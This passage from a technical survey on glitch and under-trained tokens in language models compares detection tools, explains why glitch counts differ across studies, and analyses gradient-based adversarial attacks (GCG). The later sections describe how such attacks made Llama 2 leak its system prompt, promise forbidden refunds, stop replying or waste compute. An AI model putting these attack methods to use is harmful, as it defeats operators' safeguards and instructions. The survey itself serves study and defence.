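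This standard is strict. A token that the model produces with a probability of only 2% is not confirmed as under-trained, although it could easily cause errors in ordinary use. The confirmed tokens are therefore only the worst cases.

### A check against real training counts

For most models, outsiders can't find out how often a token occurred in training, but the developers of OLMo v1.7 supplied the counts. Land and Bartolo compared them with the indicators and found a strong correlation across ten orders of magnitude in token frequency, from tokens that hardly ever occurred to the most common ones. This is the best evidence for the method, because the counts come from the training data and don't depend on how the model responds to prompts.

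They also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 suitable tokens in the vocabulary, to see what the 2% cutoff would miss:

| Tokens in OLMo v1.7 | Tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% by input length | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

The cutoff catches 92% of the confirmed tokens with a fiftieth of the prompting. A token in the top 2% is over 500 times as likely to fail as one outside it. The choice of indicator makes little difference here, since four versions based on output embeddings found between 177 and 179 tokens. (The summary figure of 178, used in the table of reused tokenizers above, matches one of these versions.)

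Most of the 993 candidates passed the test, but this is not a serious flaw in the indicator, because a fixed 2% cutoff selects the same number of tokens however few bad ones a model has. It is more worrying that the cutoff can miss bad tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of 2,966 candidates (83%) failed, so there are probably many more bad tokens just below the cutoff. The good coverage in OLMo may therefore not carry over to models with large, badly matched vocabularies.

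### Where the indicators fail

The length indicator depends on how developers applied weight decay, and they often document this poorly. The first version of OLMo had no decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo would have had to use the output embeddings. GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models apply decay only to weights that a training step uses, so unseen tokens keep short but clearly non-zero embeddings. Ranking tokens by length still works in these models because the starting values were small, but a fixed threshold near zero would find nothing.

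A person has to choose the reference tokens for the direction indicator. The thirteen impossible bytes are convenient, but some tokenizers include only the 243 bytes that valid text can contain. Land and Bartolo expected placeholders such as the "mask" marker to be completely untrained, but found that many had apparently occurred in training, probably because code and tutorials about language models mention them. Including such a token in the reference set would pull the mean in the wrong direction.

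Tokens that occur only as input cause a different error. A marker for the start of a text appears in front of many training documents, but the model never has to predict it. Its input embedding is therefore well trained and has a normal length, while its output embedding is trained only as an unused token's would be. The prompting test wrongly identifies the marker as under-trained, because the model has learned never to write it. In AI21's Jamba model, the start-of-text token had clearly occurred in training, yet its highest probability in the test was about one in a hundred million. The input embedding is a better indicator in such cases.

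A well-trained foreign word can also fail the prompting test if the model strongly prefers English and keeps translating it. When developers extend an existing vocabulary, the new tokens may have a different training history from the old ones. Rakuten 7B adds Japanese tokens to a Mistral model, and the added tokens form a separate cluster in plots of the indicators. A single ranking of the whole vocabulary may therefore partly reflect when each token was added.

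None of this works directly on closed models, whose embeddings are secret, but a public tokenizer still provides some clues. Land and Bartolo searched the published tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 2 for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since the contained tokens are likely to be left over from merging. Some of the tokens they found caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

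### Searching by clusters

GlitchHunter, a detection tool that Li and colleagues built in 2024, relies on their observation that the embeddings of glitch tokens tend to lie close together, so finding one glitch token should help to find others. It does not depend on any assumption about how training shapes an embedding.

The program links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space. The link from token $i$ to token $j$ has the weight

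$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two embeddings, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is a scale that the program sets separately for each token. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, even in a sparse region. A standard procedure called the Leiden algorithm then divides this network into groups with strong internal links. GlitchHunter tests a random 5% of each group on the model and discards the groups in which no sampled token fails. It rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until no more groups drop out.

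Li and colleagues tested the tool on eight open models and compared its results with a full scan of each model's vocabulary. Precision is the share of reported tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that the tool finds.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the vocabulary | 3.2% | 39.3% |
| Random half, common English words removed | 7.3% | 30.5% |
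| The one of 50 k-means clusters nearest the centre | 30.1% | 24.4% |
| GlitchHunter | 99.4% | 63.2% |

GlitchHunter used 73% fewer tokens than the full scan. Li and colleagues also report that it took 80% less time, but their times for the eight models average about 83 minutes for GlitchHunter and 365 for the full scan, a reduction of 77%.

The tool reached 100% precision in seven of the eight models. The published algorithm returns every token in the surviving groups, so this score would require groups with no normal tokens. A final test of each remaining token would guarantee such a score, and the tool uses about a quarter of the resources of a full scan, which is enough to include this test. If it does, the precision is little evidence of how neatly glitch tokens cluster. The recall figures are also hard to interpret, because something in the scoring seems to lower them. A random half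 of a vocabulary should contain about half of its glitch tokens, but the reported figure is 39%.

Even if the 63% recall figure is accurate, the program discarded groups containing more than a third of the glitch tokens. With a 5% sample, it tests only about two tokens in a group of 40, so it can easily miss a few glitch tokens among many normal ones.

The two methods look for different things, so the difference between 63% and 92% does not show that Land and Bartolo's is better. GlitchHunter's benchmark contains about 2,300 glitch tokens, defined by their behaviour, for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the base version. Most of the 2,300 are probably not under-trained at all, so there is no particular reason to expect their embeddings to be short.

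The evidence for clustering is also fairly weak. Li and colleagues infer clustering from a two-dimensional plot of the Llama 2 vocabulary, made with UMAP, a program that tries to keep neighbouring points together. UMAP's developers caution that it may be a poor choice when the overall layout is what matters. Many of the model's glitch tokens also contain non-English characters, which could make them look clustered, since non-English word parts probably lie near one another whether or not the model can repeat them.

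### Where glitch tokens lie among the others

As described earlier, glitch tokens cluster near the centre of the embedding space in GPT-J but not in GPT-2 XL. Summaries commonly leave out this exception, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) repeats the clustering claim for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The two kinds of embedding table offer a plausible explanation. GPT-J has separate tables, so an unseen token's input embedding stays short or shrinks towards zero. The distance of a zero vector from the average embedding $m$ is just $\lVert m\rVert$. For the vocabulary as a whole, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from $m$ is

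$$\sqrt{\overline{\lVert e\rVert^2}-\lVert m\rVert^2},$$

where the bar means an average over all tokens. If ordinary embeddings point in many different directions, they largely cancel out in the average and $\lVert m\rVert$ is small. A shrunken embedding then lies much closer to the centre than an ordinary one. In GPT-2 XL the tables are tied, and the output side of training pushes all unseen tokens the same way, which can carry them far from the rest. *GlitchMiner* (2024) covers both cases when it lists unusually small lengths and "atypical positions" as signs of a glitch token.

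Searching around the centre is unreliable. In Li and colleagues' k-means comparison, the cluster nearest the centre had about nine times the usual density of glitch tokens, but most of its tokens were normal and it missed three quarters of the glitch tokens.

*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, considers what a central position would mean for output. Suppose a token's output embedding lies inside the cloud of the others, so that it is a weighted average of them, $u_0=\sum_i a_iu_i$, with positive weights that add up to 1. For any final vector $g$, its score is then

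$$u_0\cdot g=\sum_i a_i\,(u_i\cdot g)\le\max_i\,(u_i\cdot g).$$

The token can never score higher than all the others, so at temperature 0 the model would practically never write it. The post conjectures that this is true of glitch tokens. Its author could not check this directly because the standard software failed on vectors with 4,096 entries.

More recent work on the shape of embedding space suggests further reasons for caution about distance. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether embeddings lie on a smooth surface. On a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, the number of points within radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so doubling the radius on a flat sheet quadruples the number. The researchers counted each token's neighbours at increasing distances and looked for abrupt changes in this growth rate. The test flagged 68 tokens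 in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics.

The flagged tokens are mostly ordinary words and fragments. GPT-2's list includes "laughable", "playground" and "Disney", but not SolidGoldMagikarp or the other famous usernames. On a conference poster, Robinson and colleagues suggest that such irregularities may explain glitch tokens, but they did not measure where known glitch tokens lie. The usernames' absence from the list doesn't rule this out, because a token that passes the test may still be in an irregular place.

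Their measurements do show that a normal distance around one token could be extreme around another. At short range, the estimated number of dimensions around a GPT-2 token was below 20 for a quarter of the vocabulary and above 531 for another quarter. In an earlier paper, *The Structure of the Token Space for Large Language Models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) found that nearly half of the numeric tokens in Llemma and Mistral are isolated from all other tokens. A program that reported every isolated token as faulty would therefore report many numeric tokens.

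Land and Bartolo's indicators largely avoid this difficulty because they measure how close a token is to where training should leave an unseen token, rather than its distance from its neighbours or from the centre. That place is zero in one kind of model and the direction of known unused tokens in the other. Researchers have to repeat the calculation for every model, even when two models share a tokenizer. Llemma and Mistral have the same tokens, but Robinson and colleagues found largely different irregular ones in each. The two Llama 2 chat models that Li and colleagues tested also share a vocabulary, but only about a third of their glitch tokens were the same.

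## How can glitch tokens be found from behaviour, and how many are there?

Embeddings can show which tokens a model probably never learned, but finding out which tokens make it go wrong requires testing its behaviour. The direct approach is to prompt the model with every token in its vocabulary, which is slow. Zhang and colleagues, using two data-centre graphics processors, needed about 10 hours for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B and almost 60 hours for the 256,000 tokens of Google's Gemma 2B. Several detectors therefore predict which tokens will cause failures and test mainly those.

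### Following the model's uncertainty

GlitchMiner, in the version its developers presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, looks for tokens that leave a model unsure what to write. The prompt asks the model to repeat a token $t$ and already contains the start of the reply, up to the opening quotation mark, so the next token should be $t$ itself. *GlitchMiner* measures uncertainty at this point by the entropy of the model's prediction,

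$$H(t)=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to vocabulary entry $v$. With natural logarithms, a model that gives 97% to one token and 1% to each of three others has an entropy of about 0.17. If it gives equal probability to eight tokens, the entropy is about 2.08.

Calculating the entropy for every token would cost nearly as much as testing every token. GlitchMiner instead calculates it for one token, the pivot $c$, together with its gradient, which indicates how the entropy would change if the pivot's embedding moved slightly. This gives an estimate for other tokens:

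$$\hat H(t)=H(c)+\nabla_e H(c)\cdot(e_t-e_c).$$

The estimate is a linear approximation of how entropy changes, so it is reliable only for embeddings close to the pivot's. The program applies it to the 32 nearest tokens and tests the eight with the highest estimates. The one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next pivot. The program found far fewer glitch tokens without the restriction to near neighbours. Starting from a random token worked about as well as starting from the one with the shortest embedding.

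A token counts as a glitch token only if it fails with three different prompts, because the result of a single prompt can depend on its wording. But each test checks only the most likely next token, so a token also fails if the model would correctly write its string as several shorter tokens.

GlitchMiner's developers compared it on ten models with GlitchHunter, the clustering tool described earlier, and with Land and Bartolo's embedding indicator. Each method could propose 2,000 tokens per model. The table gives the number of glitch tokens among them for five of the models and the average for all ten.

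| Model | GlitchHunter | Embedding indicator | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens than the embedding indicator on average, but almost four fifths of this advantage came from the first three models in the table, and the two methods were close on the other seven. On Llama 3.1, 664 of the indicator's first 1,000 proposals were glitch tokens, compared with 568 of GlitchMiner's. The indicator needs no gradients, so it remains a sensible first step.

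The comparison may also be unfair to the two older methods. *GlitchMiner* describes the indicator as a search for short embeddings, but Land and Bartolo recommend using the embedding's direction for models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma. GlitchHunter narrows down groups of tokens over a complete run and was not designed to produce a ranked list, which probably explains much of its poor score under a fixed limit.

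Entropy also measures only a model's uncertainty, so it can miss glitch tokens that the model confidently gets wrong. If a model gives a 97% probability to "distribute" when it should repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", its entropy is as low as for an equally confident correct answer. GlitchMiner may still test such a token if the search reaches it through its neighbours, but the token's own low entropy won't direct the search to it.

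### Classifying activations

GlitchProber uses the unusual activations that Zhang and colleagues observed inside models. It asks the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels each one as a success or a failure. For each token, it also records the attention pattern and the feed-forward values in selected layers, then compresses these measurements to 75 numbers. It then trains a support vector machine, a standard program that learns a boundary between two classes, to separate the failures from the successes.

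GlitchProber then classifies the remaining 90% of the vocabulary. The model only has to process each prompt once, without writing an answer, whereas a full test generates about twenty tokens per prompt. Finally, GlitchProber gives the repetition test to every token the classifier has flagged and drops those the model repeats correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B, Gemma 2B and Yi 6B. The averages were:

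| Method | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, common English words removed | 16.3% | 46.2% | not reported |
| GlitchHunter | 100% | 26.5% | 473 minutes |
| GlitchProber | 100% | 64.5% | 89 minutes |

Precision is perfect because the last step repeats the test that defines a glitch token. Without that step, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 0.52. The step removes false alarms but cannot add missed tokens, so recall must have been the same without it. This implies that, without the step, only about four in ten flagged tokens were glitch tokens.

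The GlitchProber abstract gives an average F1 of 0.86, but the paper's main comparison gives 0.78. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.86 would require a recall of about 75%. The reported recall is 64.5%, which matches the lower score, so GlitchProber probably misses about a third of the glitch tokens.

A larger sample helps only a little. On Llama 2, recall rose from 69% with a 10% sample to 78% with a 70% sample. Testing a random 70% of the vocabulary would find about 70% of the glitch tokens even without a classifier.

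A developer checking one model may gain little from a fast detector. A full scan finds every glitch token its prompts can detect, and it takes sixty hours on two processors, which is little computation compared with training a large model. Fast detectors are more useful to outsiders comparing many models, or to developers checking a model repeatedly during training.

### Repetition, spelling and length

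*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchQuiz, a set of tests inspired by how people learn a language. GlitchQuiz keeps the three tasks that Li and colleagues used (repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters) and adds more varied prompts. Tang and colleagues report that it outperforms existing detection methods.

The same group's GlitchPatch study (Tang and colleagues, October 2026) ran all three tasks on every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including recent versions of Qwen, Gemma and GLM. Repetition had to match the original byte for byte, spelling had to give the characters in the right order, and the count had to be exact. The models answered at temperature 0, with a limit of 64 tokens per answer.

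A token that failed any one of the tasks counted as a glitch token, whereas GlitchMiner requires a token to fail every test. The two rules can give very different counts. If an ordinary token had a one in ten chance of failing each of three independent tests, the "any" rule would label $1-0.9^3=27\%$ of ordinary tokens as glitch tokens, and the "every" rule $0.1^3=0.1\%$. The actual difference is smaller because real failures are not independent. A string that is hard to spell is usually also hard to count.

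The study also tested partial UTF-8 tokens, which Land and Bartolo set aside. Each test used whatever part of the token could be decoded. If no part could be, the model had to list and count the bytes.

### Models behind an interface

Outsiders can search closed models for glitch tokens by sending text and reading the answers, even though they can't use embeddings, activations or gradients. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo gave models a short Python list of supposed passwords, some containing suspected under-trained tokens, and asked them to put each password on its own line without changing it. The task gave the model a clear reason to copy strange strings exactly, and Land and Bartolo found that it produced fewer false alarms than other prompts. They occasionally put a label such as "Mistral:" before a suspected token to show its source and to keep the string from starting with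 a space. Models often drop a space after a quotation mark, even when the token is normal.

Land and Bartolo already had candidate tokens for OpenAI's models. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models have reused the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the candidates were the tokens that looked under-trained in those open models. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some wrote a different string and then could not tell it apart from the original, while others began repeating themselves. GPT-4o has a new and larger vocabulary, in which Land and Bartolo found other under-trained tokens, including several that apparently come from Chinese advertisements. For Anthropic's models, they used the candidates from Claude 2's tokenizer described earlier.

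Such checks depend on a good list of candidate tokens. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) didn't need one because it scanned GPT-4's whole vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. At that time, OpenAI's interface could return the five most likely next tokens with their probabilities. Waligóra asked the model to repeat each string and requested only one token of output to keep the cost down. GPT-4 was very confident for most strings, and its first choice had an average probability of 97.85%.

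A string became a candidate if it met at least one of three conditions:

- the entropy of the five predictions was above 1.0;
- the probability left over for all other tokens was above 10%;
- the first choice led the second by less than 50 percentage points.

Waligóra then repeated the prompt ten times for each candidate at temperature 1, where the model chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Ignoring spaces and capital letters, Waligóra counted a candidate as confirmed if at least one answer was wrong, and as a "major" anomaly if most were wrong.

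The scan produced 1,621 candidates, of which 413 were major anomalies, 65 were minor ones and 1,143 were false positives. The 478 anomalies make up about 0.5% of the vocabulary. The scan took about 20 hours, mainly because OpenAI limits the rate of requests, and cost $24.39.

The false positives were of two kinds. For some strings, the model made a prediction with low confidence but then gave ten correct answers. For others, it split its probability among versions of the same word that differed only in spacing or capitalization, such as "project" preceded by a tab and "project" preceded by a space. Low confidence alone is a poor test, since 71% of the candidates it selected were false positives.

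The confirmation step also makes errors. A token that GPT-4 gets wrong 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing all ten attempts ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$), so the scan probably missed many mild cases. Some of the minor anomalies may also not be errors. For "_EDEFAULT", one of the answers listed as wrong is "_ED". The test cut every answer off after one token, so this could be the start of a correct answer written in shorter tokens.

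The major anomalies are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 returned nothing for some strings, and others caused an interface error. Waligóra also used one of the worst tokens, "atrigesimal", as a function name in a short C program and asked what the program would print. GPT-4 correctly answered 42, but it used five different wrong names for the function in its explanation. When a space comes before the word, the tokenizer splits it into three ordinary tokens and the anomaly disappears.

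garak, an open-source program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, has a ready-made test for glitch tokens. It inserts strings from a fixed list into six similarly worded requests for repetition. A faster version uses 100 of the strings, and both versions are off by default. If the expected string is missing from the model's answer, garak records a hit. A separate test in garak covers only " davidjl", asking the model to repeat it and to count its letters.

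The fixed list limits what this test can find. Most of the strings come from the 2023 discoveries in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a model with a different vocabulary will usually split them into ordinary tokens. If a newer model passes, it can handle GPT-2's problem strings, but its own vocabulary may still contain glitch tokens. Hits also need checking, because a model that refuses the request will leave out the expected string too.

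Odd output through an interface can have many causes besides glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but the message that triggers the effect consists of common, well-trained tokens. They also cite a bug report about GPT-6 repeating itself endlessly, which is not by itself evidence of a faulty token.

### Why the counts differ

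Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as severely under-trained, though they confirmed only 6 of 65,536 tokens in Jamba and as many as 2,450 of 151,646 (1.6%) in Qwen1.5 32B. In the GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues labelled between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens.

The counts given earlier, 556 for Llama 3 8B and 22,026 for Llama 3.1 8B, differ by a factor of about forty. The second model is a newer, instruction-tuned version, but its vocabulary is the same size, and nothing suggests that its training was so much worse. Most of the gap must come from how the two studies define bad tokens and test for them.

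The choice of tasks explains part of it. The table covers two pairs of models that share a tokenizer. It takes the tokens that Tang and colleagues labelled and groups them by the tasks they failed.

| Model | Failed repetition | Failed spelling but not repetition | Failed only length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 | 22,026 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 | 15,878 |
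| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 | 48,287 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 | 36,045 |

Spelling and counting are hard for language models in general because they receive tokens, not letters. A model may use a token correctly without having learned which letters it contains. Across the ten models, 15% to 29% of the labelled tokens failed only the length task.

Part of the count therefore reflects the model's skill. The larger Llama model has 6,148 fewer glitch tokens than the smaller one, and half of this reduction comes from tokens that failed only the length task. Their number falls by 56%, while repetition failures fall by 14%. The two Gemma models show the same pattern, with reductions of 51% and 7%. Repetition failures thus seem to depend much less on model size. Land and Bartolo's counts similarly fall by 17% from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B.

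Tang and colleagues object that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so they think the failures have more to do with particular tokens than with a general inability to count. That is a fair point, but a token can be difficult for reasons other than poor training. A long string of punctuation is harder to count than "cat", however often a model has seen it. A larger model with the same vocabulary also passed on more than half of the tokens that had failed only this task, which would be surprising if poor training were the main cause.

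Even without counting failures at spelling and length, 11,733 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B failed repetition, 21 times Land and Bartolo's figure. The main reason is probably that Tang and colleagues count milder failures. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%. At temperature 0 it writes the wrong token, so Tang and colleagues count a failure. Land and Bartolo would not, because 40% is far above their 1% limit.

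Land and Bartolo's 2% cutoff probably explains little of the 21-fold gap, since it missed only 8% of the confirmed tokens in OLMo v1.7. It may have missed a larger share in Llama 3, for which no such check exists, but that share would have to be far larger to account for the gap.

Results for Llama 2 7B, a model that four groups have tested, show how much the procedure matters:

| Procedure | Tokens found | Share of vocabulary |
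|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1% in three prompts, 639 candidates | 20 | 0.06% |
| GlitchMiner: wrong in all three prompts, 2,000 candidates | 532 | 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues: repetition, spelling and length | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: one repetition prompt, whole vocabulary | 6,425 | 20% |

Land and Bartolo used the base version of the model, and the others used its chat version. The figures in the first two rows are also minimums, because those searches did not cover the whole vocabulary. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a single repetition prompt found almost three times as many glitch tokens as a procedure that also included spelling and counting. How the prompt is worded and how the answers are scored can evidently matter more than the number of tasks, so glitch rates from different studies can't be compared directly, even for the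 same model.

### Which count suits which question

A company whose model reads web pages or other untrusted text needs to know which tokens reliably disrupt it. The best available measure is the number of tokens that ordinary text can produce and that fail with several prompts, as in GlitchMiner's test. GlitchMiner found 1,164 such tokens among 2,000 candidates in Llama 3.1 8B, so the full vocabulary contains at least that many. Testing every token with the same three prompts would give the total.

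Someone choosing or building a vocabulary instead needs to know which entries the training text failed to cover. Land and Bartolo's count fits this purpose best, although it leaves out milder cases. GlitchPatch's broad count would be misleading here, because the same tokenizer would look 28% better just because the model using it was larger.

For software that has to copy product codes, file names or database fields exactly, the number of repetition failures is more relevant. The strict counts are too low for this purpose, because a token that a model gets wrong with only some prompts can still corrupt a record. It is best to test with the software's own prompts, given how much the results for Llama 2 varied. Spelling and length failures matter mainly where a model has to inspect individual characters, for example to check a password's length.

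None of these counts measures how many tokens can make a model produce harmful content. A model that miscounts the letters in a token may still refuse a dangerous request containing it, so measuring that risk requires separate safety tests. A lower count also does not necessarily mean a safer model, because an attacker may need only one token that works. Reducing the number of glitch tokens from 22,000 to 2,000 would give little protection if the remaining 2,000 included the most reliable ones for attacks.

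## Do optimized attacks depend on glitch tokens?

An optimized attack is an input that an automated search builds to make a model produce a chosen output. If glitch tokens help attackers, they should appear often in these inputs. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reported that they do for Llama 2, and recommended removing glitch tokens from vocabularies for security reasons. The paper's experiments also show that attacks can succeed without these tokens.

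### How the search chooses tokens

Geiping and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes it as a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs access to the model's weights. The attacker chooses a target text, such as the opening words of an answer the model should refuse to give, and adds a block of attack tokens to the prompt, usually at the end. The search then looks for attack tokens $x$ that minimize the loss

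$$L(x)=-\sum_{k}\log p(t_k\mid q,\,x,\,t_{<k}),$$

where $q$ is the rest of the prompt and $t_1,t_2,\dots$ are the tokens of the target. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to write the target.

The search changes one token at a time. With 20 attack tokens and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single changes at each step, far too many to try. GCG therefore estimates their effects from the gradient, using the same linear approximation that GlitchMiner applies to entropy. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, replacing the current token $x_i$ with a token $w$ changes the loss by about

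$$\Delta L\approx g_i\cdot(e_w-e_{x_i}).$$

The term $g_i\cdot e_{x_i}$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking at a given position depends only on $g_i\cdot e_w$. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which applies GCG to reasoning models, also scores candidates using the gradient and their embeddings.

The program shortlists the most promising tokens for each position, draws a few hundred single-token changes from these lists, and runs the model on each changed prompt. It keeps the change with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that the gradient is used only to make the shortlist. The program therefore tries a token only if the gradient estimate ranks it highly.

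### What the estimate implies for an untrained token

As explained earlier, weight decay shrinks an unseen token's input embedding towards zero in models with separate embedding tables. If $e_w\approx0$, then $g_i\cdot e_w\approx0$ whatever the gradient is, and the estimated change in loss is approximately $-g_i\cdot e_{x_i}$. The estimate therefore removes the current token's contribution and adds nothing for the untrained token. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

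Suppose embeddings had two entries, the gradient were (3, 4) and the current token's embedding were (1, 0.5). The current token then scores 5. Swapping in a blank, which scores 0, should lower the loss by about 5. Swapping in a trained token at (−1, −1), which scores −7, should lower it by about 12, so the trained token is the much better swap.

A large vocabulary will usually contain many trained tokens with negative scores. Geiping and colleagues shortlisted 256 tokens per position, usually from the 25,420 entries in Llama 2's vocabulary that consist of ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits and symbols). If just over 1% of those entries have clearly negative scores, they will fill the shortlist and exclude any token with a near-zero embedding. The search should therefore rarely try completely untrained tokens in such a model, even if some of them would work well.

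Glitch tokens might work better than GCG's linear estimate suggests, because replacing a whole token is too large a change for that estimate to be reliable. Llama models also rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so a tiny embedding does not necessarily have a tiny effect. GCG would measure a token's actual effect only if the token reached the shortlist.

By contrast, the embedding of a token that occurred a few times in training may have kept some length and point in an unusual direction, which can produce a strongly negative score for some gradients. In models with tied embeddings, unseen tokens can have long embeddings that point in similar directions. These tokens would get similar scores, so the shortlist would tend to include many of them or none. The mathematics therefore gives no general reason to expect GCG to favour under-trained tokens. In a model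 like Llama 2, it suggests that any under-trained tokens GCG does favour are not completely untrained.

### The recurring tokens in attacks on Llama 2

Geiping and colleagues wanted to show that optimized attacks can do much more than jailbreak a model into giving harmful answers that its safety training should prevent. They mostly attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, but also its 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions and other open models, including Vicuna, Zephyr and InternLM. They ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 steps, testing 512 changes at each step. For most goals, they measured success as the overlap between the model's output and the target text, averaged over 50 responses.

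One attack made the model reveal its system prompt even though its instructions forbade this. Another made a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund that its instructions ruled out. A 16-token attack forced the model to end its reply immediately, whatever text came before. A denial-of-service attack wasted the operator's computing power by raising the average response from 128 tokens to 6,019.

The researchers then counted which tokens appeared most often across all their attack runs. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, brackets and other punctuation were common, as was a fragment of the marker that separates the user's messages from the model's. "cdnjs", the name of a service that hosts code for websites, was also unusually frequent. Another group was what they called glitch tokens, and among longer tokens they listed five: "Mediabestanden", "oreferrer", "springframework", "WorldCat"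 and "Webachiv".

Geiping and colleagues were struck that they had found such tokens without looking for them. An optimizer had selected the tokens while searching for attacks, and they apparently helped to bypass the model's intended behaviour. The researchers blamed poor oversight of tokenizer construction, since there is no practical need to give repetitive strings from web pages their own vocabulary entries. They thought that checking the vocabulary or building it from better data would prevent the problem.

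### Are the five tokens under-trained?

Land and Bartolo later confirmed that two of the five, "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer", are under-trained in the base version of Llama 2 7B. Their paper, *Fishing for Magikarp*, notes that several of its Llama 2 tokens had also appeared in Geiping and colleagues' attacks, but it does not name the other three.

"Oreferrer" looks like a leftover from merging, since it is most of "noreferrer", a common setting in web links. "Webachiv" is a misspelling of the German word for a web archive, so it may come from a repeated template. "Springframework" is less likely to be rare, because it is part of the package names of Spring, a popular Java framework, and probably appears in a great deal of code. WorldCat is a large library catalogue that many web pages link to. These origins suggest that Geiping and colleagues' label covers tokens with different training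 histories, although Llama 2's training data is not public, so nobody outside Meta can count how often each token appears in it.

Two confirmed tokens out of five is still far more than chance would produce, since Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 in the whole vocabulary. If someone drew five tokens at random, the probability of getting at least two of those 20 would be about

$$\binom52\left(\frac{20}{32{,}000}\right)^2\approx 0.000004,$$

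or four in a million.

This calculation exaggerates the evidence because the five are not a random draw. Geiping and colleagues picked out longer tokens, and long tokens are more likely to come from odd, repetitive documents. If Llama 2 has 1,000 tokens of similar length and ten of the 20 confirmed ones are among them, the probability rises to about one in a thousand. That is still small, but the researchers may also have noticed these five because they looked strange, and no calculation can correct for that.

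The result also depends on what counts as a glitch token. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the chat version of the same model failed on 20% of its vocabulary. At that rate, five random tokens would include at least two glitch tokens about 26% of the time, so finding a few in attack strings would mean little under this broad definition.

### Frequency without a baseline

Geiping and colleagues report how often tokens appear in their attacks, but not how often they would appear if they didn't help. A suitable baseline would be how often they appear in the search's shortlists or in failed attack strings. Without one, it is hard to know whether the five tokens appeared often because they helped. Many of the runs also had the same goal and the same model, so a token useful only for that goal could appear many times.

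A token can also remain in an attack without contributing much. GCG keeps a token until it finds a better one for that position, so some positions may keep mediocre tokens. *Mask-GCG* (2025) learned a mask for each position to measure how much the token there contributes. It classed about 83% of the tokens in jailbreak suffixes as high-impact, and shortened the suffixes by 7.5% through selective pruning. Most tokens in these attacks thus seem to matter, but *Mask-GCG* did not sort them by rarity, so it does not show whether rare tokens have more or less impact than common ones.

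At least one of the five glitch tokens may have contributed to the attacks. In Geiping and colleagues' printed examples, "Webachiv" is the last attack token both in strings that make the model swear and in one that makes it end its reply. The last token can especially strongly influence what a model writes next, so a useless token would be less likely to remain there during optimization. But "cdnjs" also tends to appear at the end of requests, and the researchers do not class it as a glitch token.

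Later work has sometimes overstated this finding. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) cites Geiping and colleagues for the claim that the poorly learned representations of glitch tokens "have been shown to expose larger attack surfaces than other tokens". The frequency counts do not show this, because Geiping and colleagues never compared attacks with and without glitch tokens. *Single Character Perturbations* also found that many of the tokens that worked in its own attack are very common in training data.

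### Attacks with restricted token sets

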